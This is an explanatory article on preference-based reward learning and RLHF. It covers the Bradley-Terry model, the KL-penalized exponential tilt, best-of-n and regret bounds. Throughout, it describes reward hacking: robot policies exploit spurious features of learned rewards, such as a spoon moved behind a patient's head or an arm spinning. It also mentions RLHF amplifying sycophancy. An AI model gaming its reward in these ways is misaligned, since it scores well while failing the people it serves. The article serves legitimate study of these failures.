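# How reinforcement learning policies find and amplify spurious reward features

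## Learning a reward from preferences and training a policy on it

Preference-based reward learning trains an AI system for a task when nobody can write down a formula for good performance. People compare examples of behaviour two at a time and pick the better one. A neural network learns to predict their picks, and its score then serves as the reward for training the system. Researchers have used the method on robots and game-playing programs. It has also become a standard stage in training large language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

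A learned reward can depend on a feature that merely correlated with good behaviour in the training examples. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to feed a patient with a spoon. In most of the recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward favoured a low signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have favoured a low absolute distance. The two are the same in front of the face, but the signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

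### States, trajectories and policies

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the arm, the spoon and the patient's head. An *action* is what the system does next. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that sets the probability of each action in each state. A *reward* function assigns a number to each step, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of these numbers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase this sum on average.

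The setup is simpler for language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat the prompt as the state and the complete response as the action, so a trajectory is one step long. In the formulas below, x is the prompt or starting situation and y is the output, either a response or a robot's trajectory.

The *true reward*, r, is what people want from the behaviour, whether or not anyone can compute it. The *learned reward*, r̂, is the network's score. Experimenters often use a known formula as the true reward and generate the comparisons from it, as Tien and colleagues did, so that they can check the trained policy against the formula.

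### From comparisons to a score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the method to deep neural networks. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer. The researchers trained a reward network on these answers while training the policy on the network's rewards, and they showed the contractors new clips from the policy as it learned. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement whose reward is hard to write by hand.

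To turn choices into scores, they used a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring trajectory B to trajectory A depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r̂(B)) / [exp(r̂(A)) + exp(r̂(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r̂(B) − r̂(A)))]

Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Training lowers the sum of these losses over all pairs.

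As an example with invented numbers, suppose the feeding robot's learned reward for a trajectory is −d/10, where d is how many centimetres in front of the mouth the spoon stops. Trajectory A stops 20 cm short and scores −2, while trajectory B reaches the mouth and scores 0. The scores differ by 2, so the model predicts that a person prefers B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. The loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13, if the person chooses B, and about 2.13 if they choose A. The gradient raises the chosen trajectory's score relative to the other's, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the other choice, which is about 0.12 if the person chooses B. Pairs that the model already predicts well therefore contribute little.

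The formula −|d|/10 is closer to what the patient wants than −d/10, but it also scores A at −2 and B at 0, so the loss is exactly the same. Comparisons between trajectories that end at or in front of the mouth can't distinguish the two formulas, however many are collected. The formulas differ on a trajectory C that ends 20 cm behind the mouth, where d is −20. With −|d|/10, C scores −2. With −d/10, it scores +2, which gives a predicted probability of 0.88 that people would prefer C to B.

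### What comparisons leave open

Only the difference r̂(B) − r̂(A) enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the added constant can even differ between prompts. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, so researchers usually shift the scores before comparing reward models, for example to make the policy's average score before optimization zero.

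For robots, a constant added to the reward at every step cancels out of a comparison only when both trajectories have the same number of steps. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that even unlimited comparisons of full trajectories leave some freedom to move reward between steps, and place no constraint on transitions that no trajectory can reach. They also found that noisy labels can carry more information than perfect ones. If people err more often on close calls, in the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the error rate reveals the size of each reward gap, which matters for training a policy, whereas error-free labels reveal only the order.

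### Two ways to optimize against the score

Both common methods start from a *base policy*, the policy before any optimization against the learned reward. For a language model, this is usually a network already trained to imitate good answers written by people.

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm updates the policy network to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The most widely used algorithm for language models has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update.

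*Best-of-n* samples n outputs from the base policy, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, leaving the network unchanged. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe it as widely used but vulnerable to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task better. A larger n searches the base policy's outputs more extensively. Selection can multiply the probability of any one output by at most n, but this limit still allows large increases. If the top-scoring output has a base probability of one in a thousand, best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time.

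*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) compares best-of-n and reinforcement learning as two ways of reweighting the base policy. Best-of-n weights an output by how its reward ranks among the base policy's outputs, while reinforcement learning with the penalty described next weights it by the size of its reward.

### The KL penalty and the exponential tilt

In reinforcement learning for language models, developers usually charge the policy for moving away from the base policy. They measure the move by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a policy π and a base policy π₀ it is

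KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

with the sum running over all outputs y. Suppose that there are only two possible outputs and the base policy gives each a probability of 0.5. A new policy that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, about 0.37. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.) A policy that always gives the first output has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69, the most that is possible here. The order matters, since swapping the two distributions in the first case gives 0.51.

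The KL-regularized objective sets the learned reward against this divergence:

maximize (average of r̂(x, y) under π) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

β is the weight on the penalty. A small β penalizes departures only lightly and so means strong *optimization pressure*. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this weight, so a large β in their notation means strong pressure. From here on, β always means the weight on the penalty. The penalty is usually included to keep the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers, as Rafailov and colleagues explain.

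The objective has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, define a new distribution q by multiplying each base probability by exp(r̂(y)/β) and rescaling:

q(y) = π₀(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r̂(y)/β)

To see that q is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r̂(y) = β log[q(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Put this into the objective. The terms in log π₀(y) cancel, and what remains is

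β log Z − β · KL(π‖q)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum occurs only at π = q. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives essentially this proof and calls the solution the *exponential tilt*. The form is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it again in the 2000s, and language-model researchers then largely rediscovered it.

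Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt does not change the tilted policy, because the constant also appears in Z and cancels. It therefore does not matter that comparisons leave this constant undetermined. The scale of the rewards does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. An output with zero base probability stays at zero however high its reward, but a rare output can become common because the tilt grows exponentially with reward. For example, suppose an output has a base probability of 0.001 and a learned reward 5 points above all the others, which have equal rewards. Its probability rises to 13% at β = 1 and to 96% at β = 0.5, even if those 5 points are an error in the reward model.

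The derivation lets π be any distribution. A real network can only approximate that, and a robot controls its actions but not how the environment responds, so it only partly controls its trajectory. For language models, we can measure how close practical methods come to the theoretical optimum. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, computed the highest reward attainable at each level of KL divergence on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to the limit on both, while the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO stayed well below it.

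Many papers have taken the divergence of best-of-n from the base policy to be exactly log(n) − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a base policy with two equally likely outputs. If one output scores higher, best-of-n returns it with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The formula is nearly right when every output is very improbable and n is not too large, as is often the case with long responses.

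### Causal features, spurious features and two kinds of failure

A *causal feature* is a property of behaviour on which the true reward depends, such as whether food reaches the mouth or whether a solution is correct. A *spurious feature* correlates with high true reward in the training data but does not cause it. The correlation may come from a shared cause or from how the data were collected. Response length is the standard example for language models. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) frame this as a test in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*: changing the length of a mathematical solution without changing its quality should not change the reward. Agreement with the user's opinion is another example, and Shapira and colleagues derive a condition, discussed later, under which optimization makes it more frequent. The distinction between causal and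 spurious features is not always sharp. The feeding robot's signed distance uses the right quantities, spoon position and mouth position, but combines them in the wrong way.

Tien and colleagues use *reward misidentification* for a learned reward that has low error on held-out comparisons but leads to poor behaviour, as measured by the true reward, when a policy optimizes it. A reward model that fails on the held-out comparisons does not meet this definition, and its developers can detect that failure before they train a policy on it.

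*Overoptimization* is the stage of training at which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They used the large model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized policies against the smaller models' scores. The large model's score rose and then fell. Random error alone would not easily explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the learned reward were the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise were normally distributed, part of the gain in learned reward would come from the noise, but the true reward would keep rising.

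With more preference data, a policy can be optimized further before the results get worse, but the limit rises slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, in a simplified model, the useful amount of KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more nats. Their experiments with language models fit the predicted curve closely.

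Two questions recur in the rest of the subject. The first is how a policy trained only on a score finds the spurious features that the score rewards, including some that hardly varied in the preference data. The second is whether the usual safeguards (a KL penalty, several reward models instead of one, estimates of the reward model's uncertainty) catch an error that every reward model trained on similar data is likely to share.

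## Accurate reward models that produced failing robots

Before 2022, evidence that learned rewards depend on the wrong features was mostly anecdotal, such as odd behaviours mentioned in passing in papers on Atari games or text summarization. Tien and colleagues posted the first systematic study in April 2022 and presented a substantially revised version at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023. The feeding robot described earlier comes from this study, and later work on the problem in robotics builds on it. The results below are from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

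### Three tasks with a known true reward

The study used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target on a flat surface. The true reward at each step is

r = −(distance from fingertip to target) − (size of the action)²

so the best behaviour is to reach the target with little effort and stay there.

Feeding and Itch Scratching are tasks from *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), a simulator of robots that help people with disabilities. In Feeding, the robot holds a spoon loaded with small spheres that stand for food, and the person's head starts at a random angle. The true reward increases when the spoon moves closer to the mouth or food enters the mouth, and decreases for spills, hard contact and food that arrives too fast. In Itch Scratching, the robot holds a small tool and has to scratch a randomly chosen spot on the person's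 right arm without pressing too hard. *Assistive VR Gym* (2020), which reuses the simulator's definitions of success, counts feeding as successful if at least 75% of the food ends up in the mouth, and scratching as successful if the robot makes at least 25 scratching motions near the itch.

To get a range of good and bad attempts, Tien and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward and then replaced between zero and 100% of its actions with random ones. A program rather than a person compared the attempts, marking the one with the higher true reward in each pair as preferred. Their released code includes datasets of 40, 120 and 324 attempts, which give 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons if every possible pair is used.

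The reward network was small, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Its inputs included every quantity needed to compute the true reward, so missing information can't explain the main failures. The researchers then trained a policy for 1 million steps on the learned reward, and a comparison policy on the true reward. They evaluated both policies by true reward and task success.

### High accuracy and low success

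| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Accuracy predicted success poorly even across these three tasks. The Reacher and Feeding reward models differed by one percentage point in accuracy, but the Feeding robot succeeded six times as often.

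This is probably partly because most of the pairs were easy to rank. In the first version of the study, the dataset had 20 attempts at each of six rates of random action. If we draw two of those 120 attempts at random, they come from different rates 84% of the time. A skilled attempt differs from a half-random one in many ways: the arm moves more smoothly, the spoon ends up nearer the face, and less food lands on the floor. A network can rank such a pair correctly using any of these differences, including ones that don't affect the true reward.

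A robot can also fail because reinforcement learning maximized a good reward poorly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that watching a trained policy fail does not reveal whether the reward or the training was at fault. Tien and colleagues separated the two by using the learned reward to score both the failing policy and a comparison policy that does the task well. The failing policy consistently scored higher, whereas the comparison policy should have scored higher if training had been the problem. The learned reward would therefore not have pushed a more powerful algorithm towards the successful policy. The comparison policies also show that the tasks could be learned in the same number of steps.

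### What the robots did

To find out which features drove the behaviour, the researchers used *saliency maps*. They ran the trained policy once, passed each step through the reward network and computed the gradient of the score with respect to every input. Each gradient measures how much the score would change if that input increased slightly. They plotted these gradients over time, along with how much each input varied during the run, because an input with a large gradient has little effect on the score if it hardly changes.

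In Reacher, the arm spun instead of settling on the target. According to the map, the cause was joint velocity, which was an input to the network but is not part of the true reward.

The Feeding robot moved its spoon behind the head because its learned reward favoured a low signed distance. The input responsible was the vector from the mouth to the spoon. The true reward also uses this vector, but only its length. The robot still succeeded in 60% of attempts, perhaps because the spoon often passes the mouth on its way behind the head.

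The Itch Scratching robot moved its arm in circles and hardly ever scratched. Scratching is harder to recognize than closeness because the tool must be near the itch, must have moved more than a minimum distance since the last contact, and must keep its force under a limit, all at the same time. The network had all the numbers needed to check these conditions, including the tool's previous position and force. But the learned reward's gradients stayed nearly constant over the attempt, whereas a reward that had learned the rule would have depended on force only near the itch. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had just occurred. They suspect that the network learns simple correlations that hold throughout an attempt, and that this keeps it from learning a relation among many variables that each matter only in certain situations.

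The first version of the study produced different failures in the same simulator. It began with a linear reward on a few hand-picked inputs, such as the distance to the mouth and the number of food particles in it. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave success rates of 99.7% in Feeding and 90.7% in Itch Scratching. Success fell as the study added the simulator's ordinary sensor readings one by one, although the model still had the hand-picked inputs and could have ignored the rest. The learned reward put a large weight on the force reading in both tasks. Force predicts success because successful attempts nearly always involve touching the person, while most failed ones drop the food or wave the tool in the air. One robot pressed its spoon against the person's head and torso. Another pressed the scratching tool against its own base, so the tool's sensor registered a lot of force without any contact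 with the person.

The use of saliency maps on learned rewards comes from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020). In one experiment, an agent in a small grid earned 1 point for reaching a goal square. The gradients suggested that the learned reward did not depend on where the goal had been before the move. The researchers guessed that it depended only on whether a goal square was still visible, since the agent covers the square when it arrives. They tested this with images that would never occur in the game. When they deleted the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1. When they filled the grid with extra goals, it gave a negative reward even though the agent had just reached one of them.

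Michaud and colleagues also show why a saliency map cannot replace training a policy. In a grid with two goals, the faulty reward differed greatly from the true one, yet a policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. They point out that the same faulty reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would earn points for touching it. A saliency map can show that a reward depends on the wrong thing, but whether this matters depends on what the policy can do in its environment. Tien and colleagues used saliency maps to explain failures they had already seen, which is a safer use than predicting new ones.

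### What made the failures worse

The researchers next varied the conditions one at a time. To estimate how far each policy had moved from the reward model's training data, they trained a classifier to tell the policy's states and actions from those in the data, then used its outputs to approximate the KL divergence. They added the divergences in both directions, so the order of the two distributions does not matter.

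A *distractor* is an input that has no effect on the true reward. By the study's labels, 8 of the 13 input numbers in Reacher and 21 of the 40 in Feeding are distractors. Removing them generally improved the trained policy, and in Itch Scratching it also cut the divergence from 18.7 to 8.6. Feeding did not benefit, and its divergence rose from 4.7 to 7.0. The vector from mouth to spoon is a causal feature, so it stayed in the input, and the network could still use it in the wrong way. A developer who knew exactly which inputs mattered could not have prevented this failure by deleting the others.

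**Wrong labels.** The researchers also simulated a user who sometimes picks the worse attempt. Fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, but performance dropped, and it dropped much further when distractors were also present. In one comparison, a larger dataset gave worse results than a medium one, although the share of wrong labels was nearly the same (2.9% against 2.7%). In Feeding with distractors, label errors raised the divergence from 4.7 to 13.2. On the largest Reacher dataset, however, the divergence was slightly lower with errors than without.

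This result seems to conflict with the theory. Skalse and colleagues showed that label errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula make it possible to infer the size of reward gaps, which can't be inferred from error-free labels. But their finding concerns what unlimited data could determine, and a network trained on a finite dataset may fit some of the errors using whatever inputs happen to match them.

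**Hidden causal features.** In another test, the reward network for Feeding could not observe some of the quantities that the true reward depends on, such as the number of food particles in the mouth. The robot succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the network could observe everything. The paper does not explain why 97.3% is so far above the 60.3% in the main experiment, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but let the food fall off on the way. The network had compensated for the missing inputs by putting more weight on the observable distance vector, and on one joint angle and two parts of the arm's action, which are irrelevant. The divergence rose almost tenfold, from 4.7 to 45.7.

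**Network size and amount of data.** With only 780 comparisons, larger reward networks led to worse policies. The networks' accuracy on held-out pairs also tended to fall, so a developer would have had some warning. With 52,326 comparisons, the Feeding policy improved steadily as the reward network grew. The Reacher policy improved at first, but it did worse with the largest network than with the smallest. More data made large networks less harmful on average, but neither adding data nor changing the network's size reliably fixed the problem.

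**How the attempts were produced.** The first version of the study tested two alternatives to mixing random actions into a skilled policy, a method that might create unnatural data. In Reacher, attempts recorded at different stages of a policy's training gave no better results. In Feeding, a person steered the robot by remote control and deliberately produced good, bad and mixed attempts. Twenty of these produced a better reward than twenty synthetic ones, but a larger set of synthetic attempts did nearly as well. Rewards learned from the person's attempts also did worse when the network received the raw sensor readings, so the problem isn't limited to synthetic attempts. The labels in the main experiments came from a formula, so the study can't show how real people's judgments would have changed the results.

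The revised study also tried two remedies, penalizing the estimated divergence and repeatedly labelling the policy's new attempts, but neither fixed the problem.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When the true reward is known, we can compare it with a learned reward directly, without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other step by step is misleading, because rewards with different numbers can call for the same behaviour. Doubling a reward changes nothing about which policy is best. Neither does *potential shaping*, which adds

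γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a long trajectory, the added terms cancel until only −Φ of the starting state is left, and the policy has no control over where it starts.

Gleave and colleagues designed the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) distance to ignore both kinds of difference. The first step replaces each reward R with a standard form:

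C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. If someone adds shaping to R, the added terms inside the average cancel those outside it, so C stays the same. The second step takes a set of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*, and computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over it. The distance is

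D = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

The distance is 0 for rewards that are equivalent on those transitions, about 0.707 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that calculating it exactly requires every possible transition, which is feasible only in small environments. For robots, researchers estimate the distance from samples.

Tien and colleagues computed it twice for each learned reward, once on the reward's training data and once on the data the policy produced during reinforcement learning. The correlations in brackets follow from the formula. Rows are comparable only within each pair.

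| Learned reward | Distance from true reward on training data | Distance from true reward on policy's data |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 0.210 (ρ ≈ 0.91) | 0.707 (ρ ≈ 0.00) |
| Smaller network | 0.233 (ρ ≈ 0.89) | 0.598 (ρ ≈ 0.28) |
| Some labels wrong | 0.136 (ρ ≈ 0.96) | 0.164 (ρ ≈ 0.95) |
| All labels right | 0.165 (ρ ≈ 0.95) | 0.130 (ρ ≈ 0.97) |
| Some causal features hidden | 0.684 (ρ ≈ 0.06) | 0.699 (ρ ≈ 0.02) |
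| All causal features visible | 0.165 (ρ ≈ 0.95) | 0.309 (ρ ≈ 0.81) |

The first two pairs show a reversal. The larger network is closer to the true reward than the smaller one on the training data but further from it on the policy's data, where its scores have essentially no correlation with the true reward. A developer who chose between the two networks using the training data would have picked the one that was worse on the policy's data. Wrong labels show the same reversal, but the gaps are only about 0.03 in each direction, so this is weaker evidence.

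There is no reversal when causal features are hidden. The learned reward is almost uncorrelated with the true one even on the training data, so a check there would have exposed the problem. This makes sense because a network that can't count the food particles gets the step-by-step reward wrong everywhere, while one that has learned a spurious correlation goes wrong only where the correlation breaks.

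The theory behind EPIC points to the same weakness. Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on how much true reward is lost by optimizing the wrong reward:

loss ≤ 16K · ‖r‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖r‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K has to be large enough that K times the coverage distribution is at least as large as the probability of every transition under the best policy for each reward. If the policy makes some transition 1,000 times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution, K is at least 1,000 and the guarantee is close to worthless. If the transition never occurs there, no finite K exists and the theorem does not apply. A small distance on the training data therefore guarantees little about a policy that moves its spoon behind the head when almost none of the data does.

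Gleave and colleagues found EPIC fairly robust to the choice of coverage distribution and recommended a broad one. But Tien and colleagues saw it vary widely between two distributions, one of which came from a policy that had been optimizing the reward's errors. A distance is *sound* if a small value always guarantees a small loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve, and *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built the same way as EPIC is sound. Even a perfect distance would be of limited use to developers, because they learn a reward from preferences when they don't have the true one to compare it with.

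### A running task and later benchmarks

Preference learning sometimes avoids this failure. Tien and colleagues found a partial counterexample in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is mostly its forward speed. Earlier researchers had also learned good rewards for simulated running and Atari games from 24 ranked attempts or fewer, which makes at most 276 pairs. In the first version of their study, Tien and colleagues contrasted these repetitive tasks with their own three, which all require moving the end of an arm to a target. Feeding also requires a steady spoon, and scratching requires a particular motion on arrival. In running, speed matters in the same way at every step, so a simple rule fitted to the data is more likely to stay correct when the policy optimizes it beyond that data. Nobody has established which kinds of tasks are prone to misidentification, and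 three arm-reaching tasks are weak evidence for a general claim about how often it happens.

In later studies, researchers planted the spurious feature themselves so that they would know in advance what a wrong reward would look like. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti built six small grid worlds for this purpose in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024). In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stands still. In recorded attempts where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water coincides with success. A reward network that learns to favor still water will reward the agent for stopping anywhere.

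Chen and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds, which set the network's starting weights among other things. With the standard method, the average return in a grid with lava was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The spread was so large because the network learned the spurious goal in some runs and the right one in others. When the data fit both goals about equally well, chance can decide which one the network learns, so results from a single trained reward model can make the method look better or worse than it is.

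Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) planted a similar confusion in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. Their simulated robot has to handle the larger of two cubes, which always has the same colour in the training data for each task. A reward that depends on colour alone can therefore rank every training pair correctly. Because the researchers knew which correlation to break, they could test for this by swapping the colours and measuring accuracy again. In the 2022 study, nobody had planted the link between signed distance and good feeding, and the held-out pairs came from the same kind of attempts as the training pairs. The error became visible only when a policy optimized the reward and moved the spoon to a place the data hardly covered.

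## Why the policy leaves the data the reward was learned from

Held-out accuracy is an average over recorded behaviour. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, searches everything the policy can do for high scores, and nothing in that search favours behaviour that the reward model scores accurately. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimization usually moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

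It is not obvious why they should dominate there if they barely mattered on the data. The simplest explanation needs only multiplication.

### A feature's weight and its range

Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, as is typical of the last step in reward models for language. Liu and colleagues describe a final layer that multiplies the network's internal summary of prompt and response by a list of weights. In the model LLaMA 7B, this summary is 4,096 numbers. A feature can change the score by at most its weight times its range. Its range in the data determines how often it alters the ranking of a test pair, but how much score the policy can gain from it depends on the range the policy can reach.

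Suppose a robot arm should bring its fingertip to a target, so the true reward is −d, where d is the distance to the target. The learned reward is −d + 0.05v, where v is the arm's speed. In the recorded attempts, d is uniform between 0 and 1 and v is uniform between 0 and 2, independently of d.

The model misranks a pair only if the worse attempt is faster and its advantage in the speed term exceeds its disadvantage in distance. The gap between the two speed terms, y, averages 0.033 and never exceeds 0.1. Two random distances lie within y of each other with probability 2y − y². The average of y² is 0.0017, so the speed gap exceeds the distance gap in 2 × 0.0333 − 0.0017 = 0.065 of pairs. In half of those pairs, the faster attempt is also closer, so the ranking is still right. The model therefore ranks 3.25% of pairs wrong and 96.75% right, which is almost exactly the accuracy of the real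 Reacher model.

Now let the policy reach a speed of 40.

| Feature | Weight | Range in the data | Largest effect on score | Range the policy can reach | Largest effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Speed | 0.05 | 0 to 2 | 0.1 | 0 to 40 | 2 |

At full speed the policy gains 2 from the speed term and can lose at most 1 from distance, so it scores at least 1. An arm resting on the target scores 0, and no attempt within the range of the data can score more than 0.1. If the test pairs had covered speeds evenly from 0 to 40, the same reward model would have ranked only about 65% of them correctly.

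High speed does harm only if it keeps the fingertip farther from the target. If the fingertip could stay on the target while the rest of the arm moved fast, the policy would get a learned reward of 2 and lose no true reward. Suppose instead that an arm moving at speed v stays, on average, at least v/50 from the target. Each unit of speed then adds 0.05 to the learned reward directly and takes away 0.02 through the added distance, so the best policy for the learned reward moves at speed 40 and stays 0.8 from the target. Its learned reward is 1.2, but its true reward is −0.8, which is worse than the recorded attempts' average of −0.5. If each unit of speed added more than 0.05 to the distance, the best policy would rest on the target and the same error would be harmless. A feature's weight times its range is therefore only an upper limit on what a policy can gain from it, and the environment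 determines how much reward the policy loses elsewhere by pursuing it. The Reacher arm that spun instead of settling is a real case in which this loss was smaller than the gain.

Ordinary sampling error can produce a weight like 0.05 on an irrelevant feature. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it is a logistic regression on the feature differences within each pair, as Liu and colleagues point out. The less a feature varies within pairs, the less certain its weight. In the example, if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the standard error of the speed weight is about 2.5/√n for n comparisons. At 2,500 comparisons that is 0.05, and halving it would take four times the data. An error in the other direction would do little damage, because a weight of −0.05 only rewards the arm for keeping still. But a reward model with thousands of features will have some errors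 that a policy can exploit, and reinforcement learning increases the score through those.

Causal features also tend to have a limit. A distance cannot fall below zero, and a solution cannot be more than correct. Once the policy reaches that limit, only the spurious terms can still raise the score. Speed, contact force and response length have no such limit, or a distant one. There are exceptions on both sides. Agreement with the user is often spurious, but a response that agrees completely cannot agree more. In the simulated running task, speed is the causal feature and has no obvious limit, which may be one reason learned rewards worked well there.

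A neural network doesn't compute a fixed weighted sum of the inputs a person would name, so its response to speed could flatten or steepen just beyond the data. Comparisons at low speed don't determine which. The argument explains how a small error can become large, but we can't use it to predict whether a particular network's error will.

### Regret

*Regret* is the true reward lost by using the policy one has instead of a good alternative. Write J(π) for a policy's average true reward and Ĵ(π) for its average learned reward. If π̂ is the trained policy and π* the alternative, the regret splits into three parts:

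J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

If the trained policy π̂ maximizes the learned reward, the middle part is zero or negative, so the regret is at most the sum of the reward model's errors on the alternative's behaviour and on π̂'s behaviour. A test set drawn from recorded attempts measures neither error.

If the learned reward were within ε of the true reward on every possible output, the regret could not exceed 2ε, however much the policy was optimized. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a similar bound for best-of-n that grows with the largest error on any output. But tests measure average error, and the largest error may be on an output that nobody has sampled.

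*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out what a bound on the reward model's average error can guarantee. It measures that error by ε, the root-mean-square error of the learned reward over the base policy's outputs. Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the reward model is perfect except on one output in 400. Those outputs are worthless, but the model scores them 1, above everything else. Then ε is √(1/400) = 0.05, and the model ranks more than 99% of random pairs correctly, but best-of-400 still returns a worthless output 63% of the time.

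More generally, an error confined to a fraction p of outputs can be as large as ε/√p without raising the root-mean-square error above ε. Best-of-n is likely to find it once n is around 1/p, and by then the error can be as large as ε√n. Huang and colleagues proved that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and n large enough, the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

C · log(1/ε) / n + ε√n

*Coverage*, C, is the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over outputs y from the good alternative, π*. It is small when the base policy, π₀, already produces good outputs fairly often. The first term falls with n because more samples make it more likely that a good output is among them. The second rises with n because more samples also turn up more of the reward model's errors. In some constructed cases the regret does grow like ε√n, up to logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove that term.

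Other algorithms can do better, but Huang and colleagues showed that there is a limit. For any method that relies on the learned reward, and any coverage C from 16 up to the largest value possible for the base policy, there is some problem on which the method's regret is at least ¼ε√C. With an average error ε of 0.05 and C = 100, that is 0.125, two and a half times the average error.

### When a guarantee holds, and what regularization changes

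A low test error ε keeps the reward model's average error on a policy's outputs low if the policy stays close enough to π₀. Let C(π) be the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the policy's own outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on those outputs is at most ε√C(π). In the 1-in-400 example, a policy that returned only the worthless outputs would have C(π) = 400, so the limit is 0.05 × 20 = 1, which equals the actual error. For a policy with C(π) = 4, the average error would be at most 0.1.

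This suggests penalizing C(π) − 1, which is the *chi-squared divergence* from the base policy. Huang and colleagues proved that a method based on this penalty achieves regret proportional to ε√C, the best possible rate, and that its guarantee does not weaken as the number of samples grows. The guarantee requires the right penalty strength, which depends on ε and C, and developers usually don't know either. With a KL penalty, which produces an exponential tilt, in some cases no choice of β achieves the same guarantee.

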